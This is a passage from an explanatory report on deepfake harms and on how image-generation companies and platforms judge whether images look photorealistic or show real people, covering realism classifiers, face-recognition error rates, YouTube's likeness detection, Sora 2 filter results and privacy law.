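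A deepfake can damage a woman's reputation even when people know it is fake. Participants in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) described how women face blame and social punishment in such cases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes that recognising intimate content as AI-generated does not necessarily prevent the harm.

Interviews can show that a harm exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is or how much of it realism causes. Flynn and colleagues recruited people who already considered themselves victims, so the fakes in their sample may have been unusually convincing. They cite survey estimates of the share of adults affected that range from about 1.8% to 14.1%. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in several countries in which almost a quarter of respondents reported some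 form of image-based sexual abuse, with digitally altered images the least common form. The survey took place well before the surge of Grok images at the end of 2025, so the ranking may have changed.

### Sorting the harms

Some harms do not require a generated image to be realistic or to show a recognisable person. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found that people can discredit genuine footage by falsely calling it a deepfake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Clark and Lewandowsky's results are consistent with this, since their warning also made people less likely to hold the unaltered confession against Carter. Restricting any particular image would not prevent this, although having fewer convincing fakes in circulation might make such false claims less believable.

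Threats are different because the perpetrator doesn't have to generate an image. Several of the victims Flynn and colleagues interviewed lived in fear of images that might never have existed. A threat still needs a particular target, who presumably has to believe that a convincing image is possible.

| Harm | Does it depend on realism? | Does it depend on a recognisable person? |
|---|---|---|
| **False belief about an event** | Partly; a better video deceives more people, but text often works as well | Probably not, though most experiments used politicians |
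| **Damage to a reputation** | Partly; some damage survives a warning | Yes |
| **Having to prove that an image is fake** | Yes | Yes |
| **Sexual violation** | Unknown; disclosure doesn't seem to remove it | Yes, but it may be enough that the victim recognises herself |
| **Fear of a threatened image** | Only on the belief that a convincing fake is possible | Yes, the threat needs a target |
| **Distrust of genuine footage** | Not on any particular image | No |

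Harm to reputation is hard to classify because two different things can cause it. One is a false belief about what the person did, which a label should mostly correct. The other is an unpleasant association that viewers keep even when they know the image is fake. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an experiment with 1,904 Americans in which explicit AI-generated images of an invented politician lowered trust and voting intentions, with larger effects for male politicians. An experiment with only photo-like images can't distinguish viewers who believed the pictures from viewers who were merely put off by them, but one that included an obvious caricature could.

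### The missing experiment

No published study seems to measure how an image's realism affects the person shown while keeping the person and subject the same. Wegmann and colleagues varied realism but measured how viewers responded to a talk about viruses, not harm to the presenter. Kugler and Pace measured perceived harm but varied the label rather than the realism. The gap is surprising because many of the laws on sexual deepfakes cover photo-like images but not paintings.

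The easiest way to test how realism affects people's objections would be a survey like Brigham and colleagues', which requires no sexual images. Respondents would imagine that a colleague had made a sexual picture of them and shared it at work. Four groups would each read a different description of the picture: that it looked like a genuine photograph, or that it was a visibly flawed fake, a skilful painting or a crude cartoon. Half of each group would also read that the picture carried a clear label. Researchers could then see whether respondents' objections weaken gradually as realism falls, disappear at some point, or hardly change.

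A study would need about 390 people in each of the eight groups, or roughly 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one group in which 50% call an image seriously harmful and another in which 60% do. Henry and colleagues surveyed more than twice that many people.

Such a survey would still measure only what people expect to feel. A better study would use actual pictures of consenting volunteers in an embarrassing but non-sexual situation, such as taking a bribe. The volunteers would report their distress at each version, and acquaintances who had agreed to take part in a study of images would say what they believed and whether they thought less of the person. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether the damage lasts. Even this study would probably underestimate the harm, because volunteers who can withdraw at any time don't lose control as victims do.

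Researchers could also ask victims of sexual deepfakes how realistic the images of them were and compare their distress. This is the only one of these designs that would study real victims, but the results would be hard to interpret because a perpetrator who works harder to make a fake realistic may also be more persistent and threatening.

Style is also hard to change without changing the message. A cartoon of a mayor taking a bribe looks like a political opinion, while a photograph of the same scene looks like evidence. If people mind the cartoon less, it could be because it is less believable, less intrusive or a familiar kind of joke. Asking people separately how believable and how intrusive they find each image would help to distinguish these reasons.

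If victims objected to a recognisable painting of themselves almost as much as to a photorealistic fake, the realism thresholds in laws on sexual deepfakes would exclude people who suffer much the same harm. If they objected much less to the painting, those thresholds would be better supported than they are now.

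## How can a classifier decide whether an image looks real?

A classifier can predict fairly well how real an image will look to people, as long as its builders ask people the right question. Applying a cut-off to actual uploads is harder. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that its photorealistic-person classifier caught 99% of the photorealistic people in a test. But if only one upload in ten showed a photorealistic person, about half of the classifier's flags would be wrong at the error rates in that test.

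### Looking real and being generated

Most deepfake detectors estimate whether AI made an image, but a realism rule depends on whether the image looks like a photograph. A perfect AI detector would flag a generated cartoon of a mayor taking a bribe, which nobody would mistake for evidence, but not a convincing fake made by hand in editing software. It would also be useless to a developer checking its own generator's output, since all of that output is AI-made.

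In *RAISE*, Mukherjee, Dubey and Paul (2025) had 47 people rate how real 600 images looked, from 0 to 100. The 120 real photographs averaged about 77, and the 480 images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old image generator, averaged about 61. But both groups covered the whole scale, and the published percentages imply that 27 of the 60 most real-looking images were generated. The researchers picked generated images that varied widely in realness, so they aren't a typical sample of the generator's output. The results still show that whether an image was generated is a poor guide to how real it looks.

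A developer can also accidentally train a classifier to detect whether an image is fake instead of whether it looks real. *Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images* (2015) describes a network trained to distinguish natural photographs from automatically made composites. The network could have learned only to detect composites, including the few that looked perfectly realistic. It also predicted how realistic new images looked, but a developer can only find that out by comparing the network's scores with people's judgements.

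### Training on human ratings

The most direct method has four steps:

1. Collect a varied set of images and have several people rate each one.
2. Average the ratings for each image.
3. Train a network to predict that average from the image.
4. Test it on images that it didn't see in training.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained on 510 images and tested on 90. Their best model started from a network others had trained on far more images. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* raised this to 0.78 by also giving the model a short GPT-4.1 description of anything unrealistic in the image.

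These models take little compute to run, but they don't transfer well between datasets. A model trained on a different dataset, whose raters considered five specific factors such as colour and layout, reached only 0.30 on the RAISE images. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* attributes the poor transfer to the different rating instructions.

A model can also get good results for the wrong reason. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several networks to predict how authentic people found 1,367 generated images. Several reached about 80% of the best result that the raters' own inconsistency allows, but networks of one type, VGG, relied mainly on image quality. A classifier like that might underrate how real a blurry phone picture looks, even though people expect leaked footage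 of a bribe to look like that.

The networks also differed in which parts of an image affected their predictions, even when those predictions were similarly good. So if a company blocks a picture and shows the user a heatmap of the "realistic" areas, the heatmap is weak evidence of what a person would have noticed.

### Comparing an image with phrases

A developer can avoid collecting training ratings by using a general image-text model such as CLIP. CLIP converts each image or phrase into a list of numbers, and an image and phrase that match get similar lists. The developer writes phrases such as "a photograph" and "a painting", compares the image's list with each phrase's list, and converts the similarities into percentages.

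The percentages are less meaningful than they look, because they depend on which phrases the developer lists. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 to "a photograph" and 0.25 to "a painting". Developers commonly multiply the similarities by 100 before converting them to percentages, which gives "a photograph" a score of e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. If the developer adds "a 3D render" to the list and its similarity is 0.265, the score for "a photograph" falls to 57%, although the image hasn't changed. The developer still needs human ratings to choose the phrases and the cut-off.

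Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, tried using CLIP to sort a dataset of 104 million images by style. They found it unreliable because it tended to confuse what an image showed with how it was made. For example, it might classify a photograph of an artist's studio as a painting.

### Applying a written policy

Aubin and colleagues switched to a multimodal model, which accepts written instructions as well as images. They gave it definitions of 15 styles and told it to recognise photography from visible signs, such as grain, lens geometry and lighting, and never from the subject alone. They describe the results as consistent and reliable, but they support this with only two example images per style and give no error rate.

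A developer can write a content policy that defines "photorealistic", with examples of hard cases, and give it to a model along with the image and perhaps the user's request. The model reasons about the visible evidence and gives a category or score, which the system uses to block the image, label it or send it to a human reviewer.

The wording of a classifier's instructions has to fit the policy. *SpatialReward* (2026) includes instructions for scoring the "naturalness" of edited images from 0 to 25, with 0 for faults such as wrong shadows or a wrong sense of distance. These instructions are useful for improving an image editor, but they don't specify what score a well-drawn cartoon should get.

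OpenAI uses a reasoning model to check images against its policies. In tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI found that this model alone caught 87% of the rule-breaking images in standard mode and 77% in thinking mode. Those figures cover all of the company's rules, so they don't separately measure how well the model judges realism. An automated grader decided which images broke the rules by taking the consensus of ten judgements, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct mistakes the grader makes every time.

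A major advantage of this method is that a developer can change the definition without training a new model. The main drawback is cost, so it makes sense to run a cheap classifier on every image and use the reasoning model only for uncertain cases.

### What to ask raters, and when to call a case uncertain

The RAISE raters used a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent", with little guidance on what made an image real. A policy needs a more specific question, such as "If you saw this without a caption, would you take it for a photograph or a frame of video?" Raters could answer "definitely", "probably", "unsure", "probably not" or "definitely not".

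In the data that Re Depaolini and Hasson used, raters had scored the authenticity of generated images from 1 to 5. Images from prompts for non-realistic categories, such as illustration and art, averaged 2.18, and the others averaged 2.29. The scores barely separated illustrations from attempts at realism, so the scale wasn't measuring photorealism.

An average also hides disagreement. A score of 50 could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the raters are convinced the image is a photograph and half are convinced it isn't. The second case is more worrying because half the audience could be deceived. Developers should record the share of raters who would take the image for a photograph, as well as the average.

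The share of raters who think an image looks real can set the band of uncertain cases. Each RAISE image had at least 23 raters. If 23 people split about evenly, the margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points, so a share between about 30% and 70% doesn't show which way most people would judge the image. With 100 raters, the band narrows to about 40% to 60%. The developer can find the classifier scores that correspond to the band and send new images with those scores for closer review. If missing a photorealistic image would be serious, the developer can treat the whole band as photorealistic.

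Adding raters gives a more precise estimate of the share of people who would take an image for a photograph, but it doesn't reduce disagreement among them. An image that half the public would take for a photograph is still a borderline case however many people rate it. Mukherjee and colleagues found more disagreement about images near the middle of their scale, which included both real and generated ones.

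### OpenAI's photorealistic-person classifier

To estimate how many images it will wrongly block, a company needs the classifier's precision (the share of flagged images that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of target images that were flagged) at a particular cut-off. It can't get this estimate from a correlation with human ratings.

OpenAI checked uploads to GPT-4o's image generator with a classifier that gives each image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. If both an adult and a child appear, it should return "child". OpenAI tested the classifier on close to 4,000 images of children and adults, some photorealistic and some not.

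| | Images in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Photorealistic person of any age** | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| **Photorealistic adult** | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| **Photorealistic child** | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

A recall of 0.99 means the classifier found about 2,013 of the 2,033 photorealistic people. If 90.5% of its flags were correct, it made about 2,224 flags, of which about 211 were false alarms. If the test had exactly 4,000 images, 1,967 showed no photorealistic person, and the classifier wrongly flagged about 11% of those.

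The precision looks good partly because half of the test images showed a photorealistic person. The next table applies the same error rates to 1,000 uploads with different proportions of such images.

| Uploads with a photorealistic person | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 495 | 54 | 10% |
| **10%** | 99 | 97 | 49% |
| **1%** | 10 | 106 | 91% |

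The classifier is equally good in all three rows. Its flags become less reliable only because there are fewer photorealistic people to find and more other images to flag by mistake. A classifier's precision therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how common the target was in the test.

The true share of false alarms could well be lower. The other images in OpenAI's test apparently showed people in non-photorealistic styles, which are much easier to mistake for photographs of people than a screenshot of a spreadsheet is. Many users also upload photos of themselves and their families, so well over 10% of images may show photorealistic people.

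OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't give new precision and recall figures for photorealistic people, so it isn't clear whether the company has become better at detecting them.

### Why so many adults were labelled as children

The classifier missed only about 33 of the 1,113 photorealistic children, but about 270 of its "child" labels were wrong, mostly because it had applied them to adults. It failed to label 206 of the 919 photorealistic adults as adults. Since it missed only about 20 photorealistic people altogether, it must have labelled at least 180 or so of the 919 adults, about a fifth, as children.

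OpenAI deliberately tuned the classifier to label ambiguous cases "child" and acknowledged that younger-looking adults might be misclassified. Under the ban on editing uploads of photorealistic children, a false alarm prevented an adult from editing a holiday photo, while a miss could let someone manipulate a picture of a real child.

The best cut-off depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If missing a child is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking an adult, the system should classify the person as a child whenever the probability of that exceeds 1 in 10. If it is 99 times as bad, the cut-off should be 1 in 100. The ratio is a judgement about harm, so engineering cannot settle it. The same cut-off would be a poor choice for a rule that only adds a label to realistic images, because a wrong label does much less harm than a missed child.

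### Different laws need different measurements

Laws on sexual deepfakes use different tests for realism, so no single score works for every law. Developers can measure realism with ordinary pictures of clothed people, so raters don't need to see anything explicit.

| Legal test | What raters should see | What they should answer |
|---|---|---|
| **US, TAKE IT DOWN Act** | The whole image, mixed in with genuine photographs | Is this a genuine photograph? |
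| **EU, prohibition on AI systems** | The person, with the background hidden | Do the face and body look like a real person's? |
| **England and Wales** | The whole image, then each figure in it | Does any of it look like a photograph of a person? |
| **EU, labelling duty** | The image with its caption and setting | Could this be a record of something real? |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's test compares the whole image with an authentic one, so realism should also be measured by comparison. If raters judge 60% of genuine photographs to be real, and 60% of raters judge a fake to be real, the fake is indistinguishable in practice, even though many people doubted it. If they judge 95% of genuine photographs to be real, the same fake is noticeably less convincing than a genuine photograph.

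The classifier also has to receive the whole image. Re Depaolini and Hasson's networks shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and kept only the central 224 by 224, which discards nearly a quarter of it. Cropping is fine for research on general impressions, but the discarded edges could contain the only detail that shows an image is fake.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only the person has to look credible, so software would find each person and then score the face and body separately from the background. It would also have to filter out cartoonish or impossible bodies, but it wouldn't need a picture of the real person for comparison.

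In the earlier example of the lifelike mayor and the dragon, perhaps 2% of raters would think the whole picture is genuine, while 98% would think the mayor looks real. Averaging the two gives 50%, which is wrong under either approach.

A map of which parts of an image look real would help a classifier. *Image Realness Assessment and Localization with Multimodal Features* produces one by comparing small patches of the image with GPT-4.1's description of its flaws and marking the patches that match as unrealistic. However, the descriptions are often inaccurate about distorted human faces, which matter most when judging whether a person looks real. There was also no human-labelled data to test the maps against.

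For the EU's labelling duty, a score for the image alone isn't enough, because the answer also depends on the audience and the caption.

### Renders, painterly photographs and mixed styles

A policy based on appearance should treat a 3D render as photorealistic if people would take it for a photograph. The MONET categories sort images by how they were made, so they would put both photorealistic and stylised renders under "3D render". That makes sense for training an image generator, but a content policy that used these categories would exempt some of the most convincing fakes.

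Photographs can also look like paintings, because of heavy editing or soft light and mist. If most viewers would take such a photograph for a painting, it should get a low photorealism score. It may still show an identifiable person, but a realism classifier should not be used to judge that.

Photographs of paintings are hard to classify even with careful definitions. Aubin and colleagues write that a painting and a photograph of it receive different labels, but they instruct the model to label photographic reproductions of paintings as "traditional art". Perhaps they meant to distinguish a flat reproduction from a snapshot of a painting on a gallery wall. For a policy, what matters is whether the people *in* the painting look photographic, and normally they don't.

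Images that mix photorealistic and drawn elements need more than one label. A campaign poster counts as graphic design in the MONET scheme, even if a photorealistic candidate fills half of it. It is safer to score the realism of every person and every embedded picture separately and apply the rule to the highest score. This will cause more false alarms, because the classifier can make a mistake on each part. If a poster has ten drawn faces and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of drawn faces, it has about an 18% chance of flagging the poster, assuming the errors are independent.

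### A standard that moves

All the generated images in RAISE came from one old model. A classifier trained on them may learn that realistic images are those without that model's flaws, and so be less useful for ranking newer images that have none of those flaws.

Test images also need to resemble the ones people post. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* measures photorealism by how far viewers' accuracy drops when they try to tell generated images from real ones. The researchers took 39 images people had picked as good results and generated at least 11 more from each one's prompt. In 35 of the 39 cases, the picked image was harder to recognise as AI-generated than the average new one. A generator's raw output would therefore be an easier test for a classifier than the images on social media.

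Viewers' familiarity with AI-generated content also changes. Of the 47 RAISE raters, 28 had seen such content before, and that proportion would presumably be higher today. People who know what generators can do may start to doubt genuine photographs that look glossy.

Developers can track changes in how suspicious viewers are by showing new raters the same set of old images, including genuine photographs, every few months. If the average realism rating of those photographs drops from 77 to 65, viewers have become more suspicious, because the photographs haven't changed. The developer can then adjust the scale instead of concluding that its generator has become less realistic.

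## How can a classifier decide whether an image shows a real person?

A classifier can tell from a face alone that an image shows a real person only by matching the face to one on file. Matching works very well for clear photographs of people whose faces a company has collected, but most people aren't in any such collection. Developers therefore also rely on indirect evidence, such as a name in the request or an uploaded photograph.

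### Names in the request

The most direct evidence that an image shows a real person is a user's request for that person by name. Checking requests against a list of names takes little compute and doesn't require the developer to store facial data.

But a prompt can contain a famous person's name without asking for a picture of that person. For example, a user may want a birthday card for an uncle called Tom Jones, not a picture of the singer. Models can also depict public figures the user hasn't named. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, about 3,500 images from more than 100,000 requests contained public figures, and OpenAI found that the model sometimes produced them in response to requests such as "a famous pop-star". This is one reason the company also began checking the finished images.

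Private people's names are less useful. If a user asks for a picture of a neighbour by name, the model will probably generate a made-up face because it wasn't trained on pictures of her. The request shows whom the user has in mind, which can matter in likeness law, but the picture will resemble her only by chance.

### Uploaded photographs

A convincing picture of a private person normally starts from an uploaded photograph, and the developer usually can't look up who is in it. The cautious approach is to assume that every uploaded photograph of a person shows a real person who may not have agreed. OpenAI did roughly this when it restricted such uploads to Sora 2.

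A classifier can check whether a person in an image looks photorealistic instead of whether the person is real. Photorealism is easier to judge, and OpenAI's classifier misses very few photorealistic people. But this test treats a photorealistic portrait of an invented person as real, and it misses real people in pictures that don't look like photographs. It also can't distinguish a selfie from a picture of an ex-girlfriend.

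How much this matters depends on what the developer blocks. Suppose 95 of every 100 uploaded photographs show the user or somebody who doesn't mind. A ban on all edits would frustrate 95 users to stop the other five. A ban on only sexual edits would affect hardly any of the 95.

### Comparing two faces

Face recognition software converts each picture of a face into an embedding, a list of typically several hundred numbers. Developers train the software so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones.

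Software usually measures similarity by treating the two lists as arrows and taking the cosine of the angle between them. It multiplies the lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the product of the arrows' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose each list has only two numbers: (0.6, 0.8) for the real mayor's official portrait, (0.8, 0.6) for a generated picture of her and (1, 0) for a picture of an invented mayor. All three arrows have a length of 1. The portrait's similarity to the generated picture is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to the invented mayor is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If the match threshold is 0.9, only the generated picture matches.

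NIST, the US standards agency, runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.96 doesn't mean a 96% chance that the two pictures show the same person. It also warns that suitable thresholds differ between developers, algorithms and often versions. Operators have to test how often a given threshold confuses two people (a false match) and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person (a miss).

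A developer can use face matching without knowing the person's identity, by comparing the face in an uploaded photograph with the face in the edited result. A match suggests that the edit kept the person's face. If the user wanted only the photograph's pose or lighting, the faces shouldn't match. False matches are very rare with only one comparison per picture.

### Why large galleries cause false alarms

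Recognising a public figure requires a gallery, a stored set of known people's face embeddings. In the simplest design, the software compares each new face with every entry. If each comparison independently has a chance *p* of a false match, the chance that an invented face matches at least one of *N* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| People in the gallery | Invented faces wrongly flagged, at one false match per million comparisons | False match rate needed to flag only 0.1% |
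|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| **100,000** | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
| **1,000,000** | 63% | 1 in 1 billion |

Even a small gallery causes false alarms if the system checks enough faces against it. NIST gives the example of a casino with a gallery of 500 known cheats and the same one-in-a-million threshold. Each innocent visitor has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so with 10,000 visitors a day, staff would have to deal with about five false matches. A generator that produced ten million invented faces a day would cause about 5,000 false alarms a day against the same gallery.

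In practice, the operator of a large gallery wouldn't tolerate a 63% error rate and would raise the threshold, accepting more misses. The formula also doesn't fit every system. NIST notes that some algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or don't compare the face with every entry, and that some of these keep the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the gallery grows.

The table is also a rough guide because false match rates come from photographs of different real people, whereas image generators learn partly from pictures of celebrities. Invented faces may therefore resemble famous people more often than ordinary people's faces do. A developer can check this by comparing faces invented by its own generator with those in the gallery.

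A multimodal model can sometimes name famous people without a gallery because it learned their faces in training. To test DALL·E 3's block on public figures, OpenAI had GPT-4 identify the faces in the images, and people then reviewed the labels. This method could easily miss a provincial mayor whom neither GPT-4 nor the reviewers recognised.

### How accurate is face recognition?

With good photographs, the best face recognition systems rarely fail to recognize a match. In 2020 the leading algorithms missed between 0.25% and 0.35% of pairs of photos of the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. According to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of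 the people enrolled in a gallery, at a threshold that gave false alarms in one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't enrolled.

Systems have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a face recognition company, says it came first in a NIST test with a gallery of 12 million people. In a separate test that matches visa photographs with border photographs, it reports more than 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

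Mugshots and visa photographs mostly show people facing a camera. A generated picture may show someone from the side, in sunglasses or at the back of a crowd, so these results are probably close to the best a content filter could achieve.

False matches are also much more common for some groups than others. At the same threshold, one algorithm in NIST's tests falsely matched Polish men aged 20 to 35 with each other in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons, and Nigerian women over 65 in about 1 in 72. Better photographs wouldn't necessarily solve this, because false matches come mainly from similar facial anatomy and occur even in pristine images, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. The report attributes the differences between groups partly to training data with too few people from some of them.

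In one of NIST's gallery searches, an algorithm gave about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for East European women. The gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women, so there were more people to confuse them with, but adjusting for this still leaves a roughly 60-fold difference. The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the false alarm rate of East European women.

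A developer that ignored these differences could build a filter that often blocks images of invented elderly African women but rarely blocks images of invented young European men. NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the most false alarms, which reduces false alarms for every group but causes more misses.

### Cartoons and caricatures

People are good at recognising caricatures. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologists Gillian Rhodes, Susan Brennan and Susan Carey found that participants identified exaggerated line drawings of people they knew faster than accurate ones. A caricaturist exaggerates whatever distinguishes a face from the average, which seems to help human viewers recognise it.

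Software trained on photographs has been much less accurate on caricatures. A 2018 paper on WebCaricature, a collection of about 6,000 caricatures and 6,000 photographs of 252 people, reports that the best method for matching the two ranked the right person first in only a little over half of the searches. Newer models probably do better, but NIST's tests use photographs, so they don't measure how much better models have become at recognizing caricatures.

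A developer could lower the match threshold for cartoons, but that would also produce more false matches, and simple cartoon faces already resemble each other. A multimodal model might do better because it can use a politician's hairstyle, clothes and lectern as well as the face.

Whether this weakness matters depends on the rule. A filter designed around the TAKE IT DOWN Act's definition can ignore cartoons, because they don't look authentic. Civitai's ban on depicting real people has no realism threshold, so Civitai needs to recognise real people in any style. Rules without such a threshold are therefore harder to enforce automatically, even though they look simpler.

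### YouTube's likeness detection

A company can let people enrol themselves in a gallery instead of guessing whom to include. Sora's cameo feature enrols people who consent to being depicted, while YouTube's likeness detection mostly serves people who may object to it.

To enroll in YouTube's likeness detection, a person must be an adult and submit a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube makes a template of their face from the selfie video and their own YouTube videos, then scans each new upload once for that face. Older videos aren't scanned, according to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026). The enrolled person sees possible matches and can request removal under YouTube's privacy or copyright rules, or leave the video up.

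The tool is better at finding a face than at deciding whether the video is fake. YouTube warns that the list may include genuine footage, such as clips from the person's own videos, which the person can't have removed under YouTube's privacy rules. Realism matters later, when YouTube decides whether to remove a video. Tech.co's *YouTube Now Lets You Report AI-Generated Videos That Look Like You* quotes the requirement that a removable video show a "realistic altered or synthetic version of your likeness". So even if the tool recognised a cartoon of a politician, the politician would probably have no grounds for having it removed.

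Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a "likeness claim" that blocks a video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on any of four grounds, which Rijo lists:

- the person explicitly consented;
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest;
- nobody altered it or made it with AI;
- the claimed content doesn't appear in it.

The first two concern things that a face match can't show, and the last two let uploaders correct the software's mistakes. A likeness claim doesn't count as a strike against the uploader's channel. But PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) notes that the two sides can't settle by sharing the video's revenue, as they can with some copyright claims.

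In March 2026 YouTube extended its deepfake detection tool to a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, but declined to name them, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Two months later it began letting any adult enrol, though not yet in every country.

Wider access means a larger gallery. If three million people enrolled and YouTube used the simple design with one false match per million comparisons, 95% of invented faces would match at least one of them. YouTube's help page gives no error rates. Mistakes are less harmful because the enrolled person reviews the matches, and most people can tell whether a face is theirs. This safeguard would work less well for a celebrity whose staff have thousands of matches to check.

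Enrolment still leaves out most private people, because they have to know the tool exists and hand over their ID before anyone makes a fake of them. The age limit also excludes schoolchildren, who may need it as much as anyone.

### Matching voices

Voice matching works in much the same way, but uses embeddings of recordings instead of pictures. YouTube's likeness detection covered only faces until September 2026, when the company added voices to make matches more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026).

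Requiring both a face match and a voice match can greatly reduce false alarms. If each check falsely matches one time in 1,000, and the errors are independent, only one video in a million will falsely match on both. But a system that requires both will miss a cloned voice over a picture of a landscape, as well as any fake that either check misses.

On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a separate tool for singers. Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*, says the tool looks for AI-generated content that simulates a participating artist's singing voice, and lets the artist request removal or leave the content up. The tool has to recognise the voice and establish that AI produced it, so it shouldn't flag a human imitator such as Ula Hedwig.

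### Identification by context

Face and voice matching can't identify someone from their clothes or surroundings. Suppose a generated picture shows a red-haired woman from behind, wearing an apron with the name of a real bakery. A town of 20,000 people might have 200 red-haired women, but only one runs that bakery, and many people there would recognize her.

A multimodal model could read the name on the apron and detect the hair, but it would also need information about who owns the shop. Sometimes only a few colleagues or classmates know the necessary fact, or it appears in a caption that somebody adds later. OpenAI acknowledges in its Sora 2 documentation that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

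The baker and her acquaintances are best placed to recognise her. For this kind of identification, a quick way to complain is likely to help more than a better classifier.

### The privacy cost of a gallery

A company could reduce the gap for private people by collecting everyone's face, but that would seriously invade their privacy. People also can't change their face if the data is stolen, as they could a password. *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (Malwarebytes, 2026) reports that some privacy advocates worry that even voluntary enrolment will make it seem normal to give biometric data to large platforms. YouTube keeps an enrolled person's template for up to three years after they last sign in and deletes it if they turn the feature off.

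The law also restricts face recognition. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security camera footage. In Illinois, companies need written consent to collect face scans, and people can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case there about its photo-tagging feature.

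EU data protection law generally requires explicit consent, or one of a few narrow exceptions, before a company processes biometric data to identify someone. To find enrolled people, YouTube has to scan everyone who appears in a video, including children. It relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests" for everyone else. Legitimate interests can justify handling ordinary personal data, but they aren't among the exceptions for biometric identification. YouTube's position seems to be that it isn't identifying the people who haven't enrolled, because it discards their scans immediately and can't tell who they are.

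European regulators have been stricter in a very similar case. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video devices describe a hotel that uses cameras to recognise consenting VIP guests. The Board considers this unlawful unless every other guest whose face the hotel scans has consented too. Its reasoning doesn't obviously depend on how intrusive the scanning is, though YouTube could argue that scanning an uploaded video is less intrusive than watching a lobby.

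### Sora 2's scores for sexual content

OpenAI is unusual in publishing separate results for sexual content with and without a person's likeness. It ran adversarial prompts through a version of Sora 2 that didn't refuse them, graded the resulting videos, and tested whether its filters blocked the unsafe videos and allowed the harmless ones.

| Adult nudity and sexual content | Unsafe videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
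|---|---|---|
| **Without use of likeness** | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| **With use of likeness** | 98.40% | 97.60% |

The filters missed 1.6% of the unsafe videos that used a likeness and about 4% of the others. A stricter threshold alone can't explain the difference, because it would normally have blocked more harmless videos as well. OpenAI's extra classifiers for videos of real people may have helped, but the two sets of prompts may also have differed in difficulty.

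The difference could also be due to chance. OpenAI used thousands of prompts in total but doesn't say how many were in each category. The percentages for unsafe videos are consistent with as few as 125 videos with a likeness, of which the filters missed two, and 101 without, of which they missed four.

The scores measure how well the filters recognise sexual content, not how well they recognise real people. OpenAI had already sorted the tests by whether they used a likeness, so the results don't show how often Sora 2 would fail to notice that a video depicts a real person. They also don't show whether it would correctly determine that the person had consented. Since the prompts were adversarial, the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would get an unsafe video.

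## Should model policies follow realism and identifiability rather than subject matter?

Model policies should follow realism and identifiability for some subjects but not all. These are good tests for a picture that makes somebody look guilty of something, because most of the damage comes from people believing it. They work badly for a sexual cartoon of a real woman, and they are useless for a diagram of how to make a toxin. Under a sensible policy, the subject determines how much is at stake and then which thresholds apply.

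### The case for the thresholds

Most pictures of a bribe hurt nobody. The few that do usually look real and show an actual person, so a developer that checks for those two properties will focus on pictures likely to hurt someone. It can also give a better reason for refusing. If somebody asks for a fake photograph of a mayor taking a bribe, the developer can explain that the mayor hasn't agreed to it and people might believe it. Under a ban on the subject, it would have to tell somebody illustrating a civics textbook that it doesn't draw bribes, which is a poor reason to refuse them.

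OpenAI may have moved in this direction. It says its image evaluations have shifted from "raw taxonomy-matching" to assessing the risk that an output does real harm. But it doesn't explain how much realism or identity counts in that assessment.

The thresholds also match much recent law, which is convenient for a company that operates in many countries, but few of those laws use the thresholds alone. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, and Minnesota's deepfake law applies only around elections. The NO FAKES bill comes closest to a pure threshold rule, but even it makes exceptions for news, satire and biography. Recent law therefore supports combining the thresholds with subject matter more than it supports replacing subject matter with them.

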